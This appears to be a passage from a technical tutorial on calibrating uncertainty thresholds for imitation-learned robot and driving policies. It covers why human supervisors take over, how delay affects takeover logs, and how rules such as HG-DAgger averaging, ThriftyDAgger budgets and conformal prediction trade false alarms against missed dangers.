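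| The supervisor's actions | While the supervisor is in control | Provides training data and a comparison with the policy |
| Version of the networks | Every run | Ties each doubt value to the ensemble that produced it |
| Supervisor, reason and lateness | After the run | Separates danger from other motives |
| Outcome | End of the run | Reveals failures that nobody prevented |

Doubt at the moment of return is also worth checking. The supervisor presses the button to indicate that the policy can handle the situation again, so doubt should be lower than it was at the takeover. If it usually isn't, the score does not track the supervisor's judgment.

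### Why people take over

HG-DAgger interprets a takeover as a judgment that the robot has entered an unsafe region. Not all takeovers fit this interpretation in the largest public record of them, from road tests of autonomous cars.

California required companies testing self-driving cars to report disengagements, the moments when control passed from the car to its test driver. Zhang, Yang and Zhou (2021), in *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline*, used a language model to extract causes from the reports for 2014 to 2020. Test drivers initiated 7,761 of the 9,511 disengagements in their breakdown (82 percent), and the cars initiated the rest. Zhang and colleagues attribute the high share to drivers feeling uncomfortable with a maneuver or taking over as a precaution because they did not trust the car.

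Their counts of causes suggest that this explanation accounts for only some of the takeovers. They attribute 71 percent of the driver-initiated cases to faults in the driving system, most often in vehicle control or planning. They attribute another 20 percent to the test driver, a category that mainly reflects discomfort, and the rest to other road users, the environment and miscellaneous causes. Precaution and fault can also coincide, as when a driver takes over early because the car has planned an odd path. But the analysis leaves out Apple and Uber, whose reports repeated the same descriptions in huge numbers. One Uber entry reads "Precautionary Takeover or Operator Discretion", so the full record probably contains more precautionary takeovers than the breakdown does. The 82 percent figure shows who initiated the takeovers, but not how many of them prevented an accident.

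In the Tesla interviews, drivers described their motives in more detail. They took over because they expected the car to fail, felt unsafe or didn't trust it on an unfamiliar road. They also took over because they were in a hurry, enjoyed driving or felt embarrassed in front of other people. One said that the car would probably have made it through the corners safely, but "it doesn't drive like me". Nordhoff and De Winter point out that some takeovers may have been unnecessary, since nobody knows what the car would have done next. They recruited their interviewees from online Tesla communities, and 91 percent were men, so the interviews are better evidence of the range of motives than of how common each one is. Trained supervisors are unlikely to take over for fun, but they also experience discomfort and distrust.

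Takeovers made for reasons other than danger distort a doubt log. A supervisor may take over because the car is slow or jerky, even on a familiar stretch of road where the networks agree. If half the entries come from such takeovers, with a doubt of 0.002, and half come from real danger, with a doubt of 0.012, the average is 0.007, which is not typical of either group.

California has moved away from this measure. In *Autonomous vehicle permit holders in California logged more than 9 million test miles*, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) described a proposal to replace disengagement reports with metrics that describe safety-relevant events more precisely. In April 2026, the DMV announced the adoption of new rules in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*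 reports that the new metrics include system failures, immobilized vehicles and hard braking.

### Late takeovers

Even a takeover in response to real danger comes after the state that caused concern. Suppose a car travels at 5 meters per second, and the supervisor turns the wheel one second after becoming concerned. The state logged at the takeover is then 5 meters past the one that caused concern. If the car was pointing 5 degrees off course, it has also moved 0.44 meters sideways. That is more than half of the 0.75 meters that a car 1.5 meters wide has on each side when centered in one of the 3-meter lanes that Kelly and colleagues used.

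Doubt tends to rise as the car leaves familiar states. It might be 0.004 when the supervisor first becomes concerned and 0.012 at the takeover, and HG-DAgger would record the second value. A gate that used this value as its threshold would stop the policy about as late as the person did. The opposite error occurs when a supervisor looks far ahead and takes over before the policy reaches anything unfamiliar, so the recorded doubt is too low.

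A program can't match each takeover to the doubt from a fixed time earlier, because supervisors' delays vary from person to person and much of the delay is deliberate. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 people watch the same four recordings of a simulated robot exploring tunnels. Each person could step in once per recording by setting a new waypoint. The 11 novices stepped in significantly earlier than the 11 intermediate and 5 experienced participants, who gave the robot more time to free itself. One intermediate participant described waiting 10 to 20 seconds because the robot sometimes solved the problem in that time.

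Jiang and colleagues then simulated what happened after each intervention and compared it with the robot continuing alone. Robots helped by intermediate and experienced participants explored more than the unaided robot. Robots helped by novices did not differ significantly from the unaided robot, although novices reported the highest confidence. In one of the four scenarios, the unaided robot outperformed the robots that people helped. There were few experienced participants, and the analysis appears to treat each person's four interventions as independent, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. Still, everyone saw identical robot behavior, so the differences in when they intervened came from the participants.

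Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, offer a model of delay. They assume that the supervisor assigns a cost to each of the robot's actions, adds up the costs over a recent window of w steps, and takes over when the sum exceeds a tolerance α:

c(s₍t−w₎, a₍t−w₎) + … + c(sₜ, aₜ) > α

If a drifting car incurs a cost of 0.1 per step, a supervisor with α = 1 takes over at the 11th step, when the total first exceeds α, and one with α = 2 takes over at the 21st. A single action with a cost above α triggers a takeover at once. Distraction and growing trust both raise α.

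Nobody can observe α directly, so Zhu and colleagues ask for it in hindsight, on a four-point scale:

1. The policy made a minor mistake.
2. It made a serious mistake, such as one that would cause a crash within ten steps.
3. The run was about to end in failure without immediate action.
4. The robot had already crashed, or the supervisor took over too late to prevent it.

Their method, Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), uses these labels to compare stretches of driving. If one stretch led to a takeover at tolerance 2, its total cost was above 2. If another passed without a takeover at tolerance 2 or lower, its total cost was at most 2, so the first stretch had the higher cost. A network learns a cost for each individual action from many of these pairs. Because many different costs would fit the comparisons, the network also trains on the supervisor's actions with random noise added,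 and learns to output a cost equal to the size of the noise. The policy then trains to imitate the supervisor where a correction exists and to avoid high-cost actions everywhere else.

Zhu and colleagues tested LfDI with human supervisors in a simple driving simulator. They compared it with HG-DAgger and with EIL, an earlier method that learns from a fixed window before each takeover. The table shows the share of runs that ended in a collision, off the road or on the wrong side of it.

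| Task | HG-DAgger | EIL | LfDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 85% | 100% | 34% |
| Roundabout | 36% | 30% | 24% |
| Intersection | 45% | 44% | 40% |

LfDI also completed the roundabout more often than HG-DAgger (72 percent of runs versus 61 percent). At the intersection, completion rates were about equal, and the difference in crashes was little more than one standard deviation. Part of LfDI's advantage on the highway came from extra runs without a supervisor. When those runs were left out, its failure rate there was 50 percent. Accurate labels also mattered, as the highway failure rate rose to 58 percent when Zhu and colleagues replaced the supervisors' own ratings with the tolerance the supervisors had been asked to aim for.

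To isolate the effect of delay, they trained HG-DAgger on equal amounts of data from a simulated supervisor of a walking humanoid. The average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium delays and 3,343 with long delays. Late corrections teach a policy how to recover when it is about to crash, but not how to avoid drifting into that situation.

LfDI corrects the policy's training and does not use doubt, but its labels would be just as useful in a doubt log. A takeover rated 1 or 2 probably happened close to the first sign of trouble. For one rated 3 or 4, the builder should look further back in the window for that sign. Marking the whole window as unsafe would be a mistake. Zhu and colleagues tried this with EIL, using a window of 30 steps, and it worked poorly, apparently because the window contained good actions as well as bad ones.

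### Models of the decision to step in

Delay is one part of a broader question, which is what makes a person step in at all. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, treat it as a weighing of costs and benefits. Their example is a robot moving quickly toward a jar at the edge of a countertop. A person is more likely to step in if the jar is glass than if it is plastic, and only if they expect the robot to hit it. In the model, the probability of a takeover, given the action a_h that the supervisor would choose, is

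P(takeover) = Φ( Q(s, a_h) − E[Q(s, a_r)] − c )

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s. E averages over the actions a_r that the supervisor expects from the robot. The constant c represents the effort of taking over, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The full model also averages over the actions the supervisor might choose.

Suppose the supervisor's own action is worth 10, and they expect the robot's to be worth 8 because it may break the glass jar. With c = 1, the takeover probability is Φ(1), or 84 percent. If the jar is plastic and they expect the robot's action to be worth 9.5, the probability is Φ(−0.5), or 31 percent. If the controls are so awkward that c = 3, the supervisor takes over only 16 percent of the time, even when the jar is glass.

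The formula does not include the robot's real next action, so a supervisor with a wrong idea of the policy will take over when the robot was about to do the right thing, or leave it alone when it was about to fail. Korkmaz and Bıyık therefore showed participants three runs of the policy before asking them to supervise it, which any collection procedure could also do. Because the formula includes an effort term, logs gathered with a steering wheel may not be comparable to those gathered with a game controller. A decision to leave the robot alone also reflects this weighing, so steps without a takeover carry information about the policy. MILE uses these steps in training, whereas HG-DAgger ignores them.

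Korkmaz and Bıyık tested the model with ten people who supervised a real arm fitting a block through a matching hole. The model predicted takeovers better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds or a baseline that always predicted no takeover. This supports the model as a predictor, but does not confirm its account of how people decide to step in. In particular, they tuned c for each task rather than measuring effort. They acknowledge that the model assumes the supervisor has an accurate idea of the robot and considers only the current state, although people may wait for a recoverable failure before they act.

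*Q-OIL* provides evidence that the robot's recent progress affects when people take over. Eight people experienced in controlling robots remotely each supervised a simulated arm as it learned three tasks, producing 24 training runs and about 200,000 recorded steps. Teegavarapu and colleagues trained a separate reference policy for each task and used its value estimates to judge every state and action. The quality of the robot's current action, relative to the best available one, was nearly the same at takeovers as elsewhere. But before takeovers, the estimated value of the robot's situation had stopped rising or had begun to fall, and this held for every participant.

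From this they built a model in which a takeover is likely when the value has risen by less than a set amount over the last k steps. On held-out data, they compared it with a rule based on the quality of the current action and with random guesses at the true takeover rate:

| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Stalled progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| Poor current action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Random | 8.4% | 8.4% |

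Precision is the share of predicted takeovers that were real, and recall is the share of real takeovers that the model predicted. Stalled progress is the best predictor of the three, but more than four in five of its predictions were wrong. The setting may also have favored it, because the tasks were simulated manipulation in which the robot could not injure anyone. According to the study's protocol, participants stepped in when the robot was failing or making too little progress. Supervisors of a moving car may well give danger more weight.

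When a person takes over because the robot has stalled, the ensemble's uncertainty may be low. A gripper hovering above an object may be in a position that appears in hundreds of demonstrations, so the networks can agree completely while the robot makes no progress.

The human corrections were only somewhat better than the robot actions they replaced. By the reference policy's estimates, the human action was better in 51.8 to 69.9 percent of corrections, where chance would give 50. The robot ended up further from its goal in 30.1 percent of the stretches under human control. These results partly reflect how the reference policy rates actions. A person who grasps an object from the left gets a low rating if the policy has learned to grasp it from the right, even if both ways work. The controls, which allowed no rotation, may also have made the corrections worse. Even so, the results show that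 a takeover doesn't always mean the policy's next action was bad.

### Checking the log

A takeover can have many causes, so a builder should test the log before using it to set a threshold or train a risk predictor.

Agreement between supervisors is the easiest property to test. Following the design of Jiang and colleagues, the builder can show several people the same recorded runs and ask each to mark when they would step in. If the marks are within a second of each other, the log reflects something about the robot's situation, but if they are ten seconds apart, a limit based on one supervisor's log reflects that person's patience. Agreement may be lower in real use, because controlling a robot is more demanding than watching a recording.

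When comparing supervisors, the builder should give more weight to when they step in than to what they do afterward. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much human actions varied across 20 demonstrations of hanging a decorative knot. People acted consistently while picking up the knot but inconsistently in the states that required precision. If two supervisors correct the robot differently in such a state, that does not mean either was wrong to take over.

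A second test is to replay the situation in simulation without the takeover. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, does this for its disengagements. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe the procedure:

1. The simulation starts from the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, and runs the software version that was driving at the time on the recorded sensor data.
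2. A program checks whether the simulated car ever overlaps with the recorded positions of other road users.
3. If it does, a model of human braking and swerving replaces their recorded movements, because they would have reacted to a car that behaved differently.
4. If there is still contact, analysts estimate how severe it would have been.

Over 6.1 million miles with trained operators in 2019, more than 99.9 percent of disengagements led to no contact when replayed in simulation, and the replays produced 29 contacts in total. The percentage doesn't measure how often worried drivers were mistaken, because Waymo counts every exit from automated mode as a disengagement and only a tiny fraction have to do with safety. Each replay also covers only a few seconds and assumes one fixed reaction from each road user, and a replay without contact can still include a dangerously close pass. Even so,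 the replays identify the few takeovers that most clearly prevented a collision, and those are the most valuable entries in a log meant to set a safety limit. The third step is unnecessary for a test like HG-DAgger's, where the parked cars never react.

When an exact replay is impossible, a builder can compare similar situations with and without human help. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) reports such a comparison for robot exploration in simulation. The robot explored an average of 7.7 square meters more (95 percent confidence interval, 6.5 to 9.0) after an intervention than when it continued alone under closely matched conditions. This average cannot show whether any particular takeover was necessary.

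For the remaining check, the supervisor should go back after each run and label every takeover as immediate danger, precaution, stalled progress, discomfort or style, or accident. Precaution needs its own label because a careful supervisor may be right to act even when the replay ends well. The builder can then compare ensemble uncertainty before each kind of takeover with uncertainty during ordinary operation. If uncertainty is no higher before the takeovers labeled as immediate danger than during ordinary operation, no threshold on this score will separate the two.

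## Setting the threshold

Choosing a threshold from a log of doubt values and takeovers requires first deciding what the threshold should achieve. It could match the level of doubt at which people usually step in, keep the number of alarms within what a supervisor can handle, or limit either false alarms or misses. These aims lead to different rules, which can produce very different thresholds from the same log.

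An invented data set makes the comparison concrete. While a driving policy is in training, it controls the car for 10,000 steps and the supervisor takes over 80 times. Reviewing the runs afterward, the supervisor labels 20 of these takeovers as immediate danger. In thousandths, the doubt at those 20 takeovers, from earliest to latest, is:

2.6, 2.4, 2.8, 1.9, 2.2, 1.3, 1.7, 2.0, 1.5, 0.7, 1.2, 1.4, 1.8, 0.5, 1.5, 0.8, 1.1, 0.9, 1.6, 0.6

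The finished policy then completes 20 runs of about 100 steps each without help. The peak doubt in each run, from lowest to highest, is:

0.21, 0.28, 0.33, 0.37, 0.42, 0.46, 0.51, 0.55, 0.58, 0.64, 0.69, 0.73, 0.78, 0.84, 0.91, 0.97, 1.05, 1.18, 1.42, 1.87

For simplicity, we assume that the doubt at each takeover was the highest since the policy last received control. The gate closes as soon as doubt exceeds the threshold.

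### Averaging the doubt at takeovers

HG-DAgger's threshold is the mean doubt over the last quarter of the logged takeovers. If the log holds N entries, d₁ to d_N, and m is a quarter of N, then

τ = (d₍N−m+1₎ + … + d_N) / m

With 20 entries, m is 5 and the threshold is (0.8 + 1.1 + 0.9 + 1.6 + 0.6)/5 = 1.0. A programmer should follow this definition, which Kelly and colleagues give in words, rather than their printed equation. With entries numbered from 1, the equation sums six values, the 15th through the 20th, but divides by five, which would give 1.3.

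The rule uses late takeovers because doubt falls as the networks train on more data. In the example, doubt averages 1.7 over the first 15 takeovers and 1.0 over the last five, although the situations may have been equally dangerous. Kelly and colleagues chose the last quarter of takeovers because they wanted policies that resembled the finished one, but also enough takeovers for a stable average. HG-DAgger trains the networks once more after the last round, so even a threshold based on the latest takeovers is probably somewhat too high for the finished ensemble.

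Averaging the uncertainty values recorded at takeovers makes sense if driving becomes unsafe at one particular level of uncertainty. The supervisor sometimes reacts early and sometimes late, so the values scatter around that level, and their mean is a reasonable estimate of it. But dangerous situations may differ in how much uncertainty they produce. If a sharp bend is dangerous at 0.6 and a parked car at 1.6, a threshold of 1.0 stops the policy too late at the bend and too early near the parked car.

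Three of the last five takeovers had doubt values (0.8, 0.9 and 0.6) below the threshold computed from all five. In those three cases, the gate would have stayed open when the supervisor judged the car to be in danger and grabbed the wheel. Because the threshold is the mean of the values, some of them will always lie at or below it. If doubt at takeovers is spread symmetrically, about half will. A single very high value raises the threshold and can leave even more takeovers below it. If the 1.6 had been 3.6, the threshold would be 1.4, with four of the five takeovers below it.

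The formula does not control false alarms either, because it leaves out doubt values from ordinary driving. In the example, 4 of the 20 successful runs exceed the threshold it gives. A builder who sets the threshold to the mean over takeovers therefore has to measure both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate.

The mean of five values is also imprecise. Its standard error is 0.17, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.5. A threshold of 0.5 would interrupt 14 of the 20 successful runs, while a threshold of 1.5 would interrupt only one.

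The rule nevertheless worked well in the one task where Kelly and colleagues examined it closely. For 40 random arrangements of parked cars, they compared the area that the threshold marked as safe with the road that was actually free. The learned threshold was close to the best possible on every measure they used. In the arrangement they mapped in detail, a fairly small increase in the threshold made dangerous places count as safe, and a decrease made safe places count as dangerous. All the hazards were stationary cars and road edges, so a single threshold plausibly suited them all. The rule also has a clearer rationale than that of an earlier algorithm, Confidence-Based Autonomy, which set its limit at three times the average distance between neighboring data points, without using anyone's judgment of danger.

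### Matching the frequency of takeovers

HG-DAgger sets its threshold from the doubt at takeovers, without using how often they occur. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna et al., 2021) instead uses a budget that the supervisor chooses, which is the share of time steps at which the robot may ask for help. After every episode, the program recalculates the threshold as the (1 − budget) quantile of the scores of all states the policy has visited, so the share of scores above it equals the budget.

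The rate of past takeovers can serve as a budget. In the example, there were 80 takeovers in 10,000 steps, so the budget is 0.8 percent of steps. The program sorts the 10,000 doubt values from lowest to highest and uses the 9,920th as the threshold, which leaves 80 steps above it. Suppose this value is 1.3.

This rule requires no labels and works with uncertainty measured in any units, which saves a lot of trial and error. Hoque and colleagues tested several methods for 10,000 steps each on a simulated task in which a robot arm threads a ring over a cylinder. SafeDAgger, with the limit its inventors recommend, classified about 20 percent of states as unsafe and produced 334 requests for help. ThriftyDAgger, with a budget of 1 percent, produced 84. A person who decided when to step in did so 124 times.

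However, the 80 steps with the highest doubt may not be the ones at which the supervisor took over. In the example, 8 of the 20 dangerous takeovers happened at a doubt of 1.3 or less. The rule would also flag 0.8 percent of steps whether the policy was flawless or in danger a tenth of the time. It controls the supervisor's workload but does not control either error rate.

The threshold controls even the supervisor's workload only approximately, because several steps above it can produce a single alarm. Uncertainty usually stays high for a while. If the 80 steps above the threshold form eight stretches of ten, a gate would raise only eight alarms, since the supervisor takes control at the first step of each stretch and the policy never drives the other nine. If uncertainty instead fluctuates around the threshold and control returns to the policy immediately, the gate can raise several alarms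 in a second. ThriftyDAgger avoids this by making the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for requesting help. The supervisor keeps control until the policy's proposed action is close to their own and the policy's estimated risk of failing the task is below the median for the states visited so far. A builder who wants a certain number of alarms should therefore replay the log with the intended rule for returning control and count them.

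ThriftyDAgger applies its budget separately to the ensemble's variance, which it uses as a measure of novelty, and to the learned estimate of risk. Either can trigger a request. This is why a budget of 1 percent produced switches to the supervisor at a rate of 1.15 percent for novelty plus 0.79 percent for risk. Each rate is near 1 percent, but together they come to almost twice the budget. Neither matches it exactly, partly because the thresholds come from states visited earlier, while the policy and the risk estimate keep changing. Someone who wants 1 percent in total from two scores could start by allowing each 0.5 percent. (The raw counts give a lower total. The robot made 84 requests in the 5,847 steps that it controlled, or 1.4 percent, so the published rates evidently rest on a different count of steps.)

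The budget also limits only how often the robot requests help, not how long the supervisor then stays in control. The supervisor controlled the other 4,153 steps, an average of 49 per request, so with a budget of 1 percent, the supervisor still controlled 42 percent of the steps.

### Limiting false alarms

Conformal prediction derives a threshold from the ranking of past cases, which gives the builder a guarantee about the error rate. For false alarms, the method requires only successful runs. A gate interrupts a successful run if doubt exceeds the threshold even once, so the builder uses each run's peak doubt.

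Suppose the builder has the peaks of n successful runs, and the policy is about to make one more run that would also succeed. If nothing distinguishes the new run from the old ones, its peak is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. Let the threshold be the k-th lowest of the old peaks. The new run then causes an alarm only if its peak lands in one of the n + 1 − k places above the threshold. Leaving ties aside,

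P(false alarm) = (n + 1 − k) / (n + 1)

To keep this at or below a chosen level α, the builder takes the smallest whole number k that is at least (1 − α)(n + 1).

For α = 10 percent and ten runs, (1 − α)(n + 1) is 9.9, so k is 10. The threshold is the highest peak, and the chance of a false alarm is 1/11, or 9.1 percent. For 20 runs the product is 18.9, so k is 19. The threshold is the second-highest peak, 1.42 in the example, and the chance of a false alarm is 2/21, or 9.5 percent. With eight runs or fewer, k would be larger than n, so no finite threshold can guarantee a false-alarm chance of at most 10 percent, and only a gate that never closes would meet that limit.

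Many programs skip the "+ 1" and take the plain 90 percent quantile of the recorded peaks. With ten runs, this is the ninth-lowest peak or slightly more, depending on the software. A threshold at the ninth-lowest peak gives a 2/11 (18 percent) chance of a false alarm, almost twice the intended 10 percent. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) uses the plain quantile and acknowledges that the difference is not negligible even with a few tens of demonstrations.

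Ranking individual steps instead of whole runs is a more serious departure, because a run has many steps and each is another chance for a false alarm. In *Rewind-IL*, Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues (2026) measure how much a robot's latest plan differs from the one it made a step earlier. They pool the scores of all steps from ten successful runs and set the threshold so that a share α of the scores exceed it. If 5 percent of steps exceed the threshold and a run has 100 independent steps, 99.4 percent of successful runs will set off an alarm. If 0.1 percent of steps exceed it, 9.5 percent of successful runs will. Real steps are not independent, so the true figures are lower, but the false alarm rate per run is still higher than the rate per step.

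Zheng and colleagues found that average balanced accuracy rose from 0.51, roughly the level of guessing, to 0.95 as they lowered α from 5 percent to 0.1 percent. They explain that a looser threshold triggers alarms on harmless jumps in the score when the robot moves from one part of the task to the next. At the strictest setting, about 2 percent of successful runs still caused an alarm, 20 times the nominal 0.1 percent. They needed no failed runs to set the threshold at a given α, but they did need them to compare the settings.

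A single threshold for the whole run can also be too crude. If doubt is normally 0.3 on a straight road and 1.2 beside a parked car, a threshold of 1.42 can miss a large, suspicious rise on the straight road. Rolland and colleagues let the threshold vary over time. Their score measures how far the movements of objects in a scene depart from those in expert demonstrations. They set aside some demonstrations for calibration and split these into two groups. They use one group to compute the average score at each time step. For each demonstration in the other group, they find the largest deviation from that average at any step, and a quantile of these deviations sets how far above the average the threshold lies. Using the largest deviation preserves the guarantee for whole runs. The method assumes that different runs reach the same stage of the task at about the same time, which holds better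 for a robot arm repeating a fixed task than for a car in traffic.

The level α needs care even when it refers to whole runs. When Rolland and colleagues set it at 5 percent, their detectors flagged between 0.2 and 3 percent of normal steps, and at 99 percent they flagged 10 to 15 percent. Some difference between α and the share of flagged steps is unavoidable, because even one flagged step in a hundred makes the whole run a false alarm, though Rolland and colleagues treat the difference as a mismatch. Their main results average over levels from 80 to 95 percent. At those levels, a gate that stopped the robot at the first alarm would interrupt most successful runs.

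None of these rules limits misses, because they use only successful runs. If every failing run had a doubt of zero, the threshold in the example would still be 1.42, and the gate would miss every failure. The robot experiments of Römer and colleagues show how much the two error rates can differ. For each task, they set the threshold at the plain 90 percent quantile of the peaks, using 20 successful runs in simulation and 10 on a real arm.

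| Test | Difference from the calibration runs | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block (simulated) | None | 11% | 62% |
| Household tasks (simulated) | Changed cameras, lighting, layout and so on | 34% | 8% |
| Three tasks on a real arm | New objects in the background | 13% | 40% |

The intended false-alarm rate was 10 percent for every task. In the block-pushing task, where conditions did not change, the actual rate was about what the ranking argument predicts, but the detector missed most failures. In the household tasks, it caught almost every failure but interrupted a third of the successful runs. Averages also hide differences between tasks. On the real arm, the false-alarm rate was 1 percent for stacking bowls and 29 percent for placing a bowl on a plate.

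### Limiting misses

The same argument works in reverse if the builder ranks failures. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) develops it for warning systems in which a missed danger matters more than an unnecessary alert. Low scores mean danger in that paper, so the version below reverses the direction to fit doubt, where high scores mean danger.

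Suppose the builder has the peak doubts of f failures, and another failure is on its way. Its peak is equally likely to take any of the f + 1 places in the ranking. If the threshold is the j-th lowest of the recorded peaks, the gate misses the new failure only when its peak lands in one of the j places below:

P(miss) = j / (f + 1)

The builder chooses the largest j that keeps the chance of a miss at or below the target, here 10 percent. With 10 failures, j is 1, so the threshold is the lowest peak and the chance of a miss is 9.1 percent. With 20 failures, j is 2 and the chance is 9.5 percent. If the 20 dangerous takeovers in the example stand in for failures, the threshold is the second-lowest value, 0.6. With fewer than nine failures, even a j of 1 gives a chance above 10 percent, so the gate must always stay closed.

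This protection causes false alarms, since 11 of the 20 successful runs in the example exceed 0.6. Luo and colleagues show that some false alarms result from having little data. They prove that any rule that relies only on the ranking of scores has a false-alarm rate of at least 1 − (f + 1)ε, where f is the number of failures in the data and ε is the permitted miss rate. With 10 failures and a permitted miss rate of 5 percent, at least 45 percent of safe situations will cause an alarm, however good the score is. Their procedure requires more than 19 failures for a 5 percent miss rate, and they recommend about 30 to keep false alarms low.

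More data removes the false alarms caused by having too little data, but not those caused by a poor uncertainty score. If safe and dangerous situations often produce the same score, no threshold can separate them. The guarantee on missed dangerous situations holds even if the score is useless, but the result is more false alarms.

With a good score, the rule can limit misses without causing many false alerts. Luo and colleagues built a driver alert that predicts where nearby cars will go and computes how close they will come. They tested it on two sets of recorded driving, and most experiments used only about 50 dangerous situations for calibration. Misses stayed below the guaranteed limit, and in many settings fewer than 1 percent of safe situations caused an alert. However, predicted distance measures collision risk more directly than disagreement between networks does, so a gate based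 on disagreement should not be expected to do as well.

Takeovers can replace failures in the ranking, and they are easier to collect because the supervisor prevents the crash. The 60 takeovers for style, stalled progress and other reasons should be left out, since the gate is not supposed to react to them. The builder should also decide how early an alarm must come. If the fallback needs one second to act, only the doubt up to one second before the takeover should count. This will usually lower the peaks, and therefore the threshold. In the example, leaving out the last second might reduce the second-lowest peak from 0.6 to 0.4, and 16 of the 20 successful runs would then cause an alarm.

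Even with a carefully prepared log of takeovers, the threshold limits misses only in situations where this supervisor would have taken over. The ranking does not include failures that the supervisor did not notice.

### What the guarantees assume

Both guarantees depend on exchangeability, which means that the recorded cases and the new one are equally likely to occur in any order. Exchangeability is a weaker requirement than independence, but it is easy to violate.

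Retraining violates this assumption because the recorded uncertainty values come from earlier versions of the networks. In the example, the 20 takeovers accumulated while the policy was changing, and the early values are clearly higher than the late ones. The 9.5 percent miss rate is therefore not strictly guaranteed for the finished policy. If the builder keeps only the last five takeovers, the most cautious threshold available is the lowest value, 0.6, and the chance of a miss is 1/6, or 17 percent. Favoring late takeovers, as HG-DAgger does, thus makes the values less outdated but leaves fewer of them for setting the threshold. The cleaner solution is to freeze the policy after training and collect new runs for calibration.

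These runs must not be part of the networks' training data, where uncertainty is unusually low. A threshold based on peak uncertainty in the original demonstrations would be too low and cause too many false alarms in new runs.

The assumption also fails when the surroundings change. Römer and colleagues calibrated on household tasks under normal conditions. When conditions changed, the false-alarm rate ranged from 23 percent with objects in a new arrangement to 46 percent with the cameras moved. Luo and colleagues point out that collecting a new calibration set is practical when conditions change, because the method needs only a few dozen dangerous cases. Collecting those cases on a physical robot can still involve a few dozen near-crashes.

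Several cases from the same run are not independent evidence. If a supervisor takes over three times within ten seconds because of the same parked car, the log contains only one situation. Luo and colleagues suggest drawing each calibration case from a different driving scene. The new cases can then come from a single scene, because the guarantee applies to each of them separately.

However, the promise does not prevent many misses from happening at once. One driver rarely faces more than one potential collision, so a 5 percent chance of a missed warning describes that driver's risk well. But if a company runs the same software on a thousand robots, and uncertainty stays low for a certain kind of obstacle that appears everywhere in the same week, the whole fleet will miss it. Luo and colleagues found that misses were not strongly correlated in their two driving data sets, but the method does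 not guarantee this elsewhere.

The threshold also depends on which runs the builder happens to collect. The 9.1 and 9.5 percent figures are averages over all the calibration sets that could have come up, but a builder has only one. Suppose the highest peak among the first ten successful runs in the example was 1.18, and the other ten included the peaks of 1.42 and 1.87. A builder with only the first ten runs would set the threshold at 1.18, while a builder with only the other ten would set it at 1.87.

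If the builder sets the threshold at the highest peak from ten successful runs, the true false-alarm rate exceeds 20 percent when none of the ten peaks lies in the top fifth of all possible peaks. The chance of that is 0.8¹⁰, or 11 percent. With 20 runs and the threshold at the second-highest peak, the chance of a false-alarm rate above 20 percent falls to 7 percent. The same figures apply to the miss rate when the builder ranks failures.

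A builder who wants to be nearly certain about one particular threshold needs more data. Using a standard statistical bound, Luo and colleagues calculate that 95 percent confidence in a miss rate of at most 5 percent requires about 600 failures. The simplest case, where the threshold is the lowest peak among the failures, requires only 59, because the chance that the true miss rate exceeds 5 percent is then 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 percent. But most takeover logs contain far fewer than 59 failures of a frozen policy.

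### Choosing between the rules

The table applies each rule to the example. The gate "stays open" at a takeover if doubt was at or below the threshold, and each such case is a miss.

| Rule | Threshold | Gate stays open, all 20 dangerous takeovers | Gate stays open, last 5 | Successful runs interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the last five takeovers | 1.0 | 5 | 3 | 4 of 20 |
| Frequency of takeovers, 0.8% | 1.3 | 8 | 4 | 2 of 20 |
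| Successful runs, at most 10% false alarms | 1.42 | 9 | 4 | 1 of 20 |
| Dangerous takeovers, at most 10% misses | 0.6 | 2 | 1 | 11 of 20 |

Both conformal thresholds are worth computing whenever the data allow it. Keeping false alarms within 10 percent requires a threshold of at least 1.42, and keeping misses within 10 percent requires one of at most 0.6. No threshold does both, so the builder must accept more errors of one kind or find a better score. If the successful runs had given 0.6 and the takeovers 1.42, any threshold between them would have met both targets.

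When the targets conflict, the choice of threshold depends on how common failures are and how bad each kind of error is. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 runs would fail, and that the table's error rates for all 20 takeovers hold for new runs. A threshold of 0.6 would give 5 misses and about 520 false alarms, and a threshold of 1.42 would give about 22 misses and 48 false alarms. Of the four thresholds, 1.42 is best if a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, and 0.6 is best if a miss is 50 times as bad.

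Ranking failures or dangerous takeovers therefore suits cars and other machines that can injure people, provided that a false alarm triggers a tolerable response, such as slowing down. It requires at least a few dozen such cases, which a simulator may supply more safely than road testing. Ranking successful runs is better for a robot arm that might drop a cup, where failures do little harm and constant interruptions would make the robot useless. It is also the only conformal option when the builder has no recorded failures.

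A frequency budget suits training under human supervision, especially when one person watches several robots and has limited attention for each. It should not be the safety limit for a robot working without supervision, because it would allow the same number of alarms no matter how dangerous the policy became.

HG-DAgger sets the threshold by averaging the doubt recorded at human takeovers. This method needs the least data, since a handful of takeovers is enough, so the average is a reasonable starting threshold while a person is still watching and the complete log is growing. Once the log contains full runs, the builder can replace the average with a threshold that has a stated error rate.

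## Training a risk predictor on the takeovers

All the rules for setting a threshold use takeovers only to choose a cutoff on the doubt score, so none of them helps when doubt is as low in a dangerous state as in safe ones. Takeovers can instead serve as training examples for a network that predicts how dangerous each state is. The gate then uses this prediction instead of doubt or alongside it.

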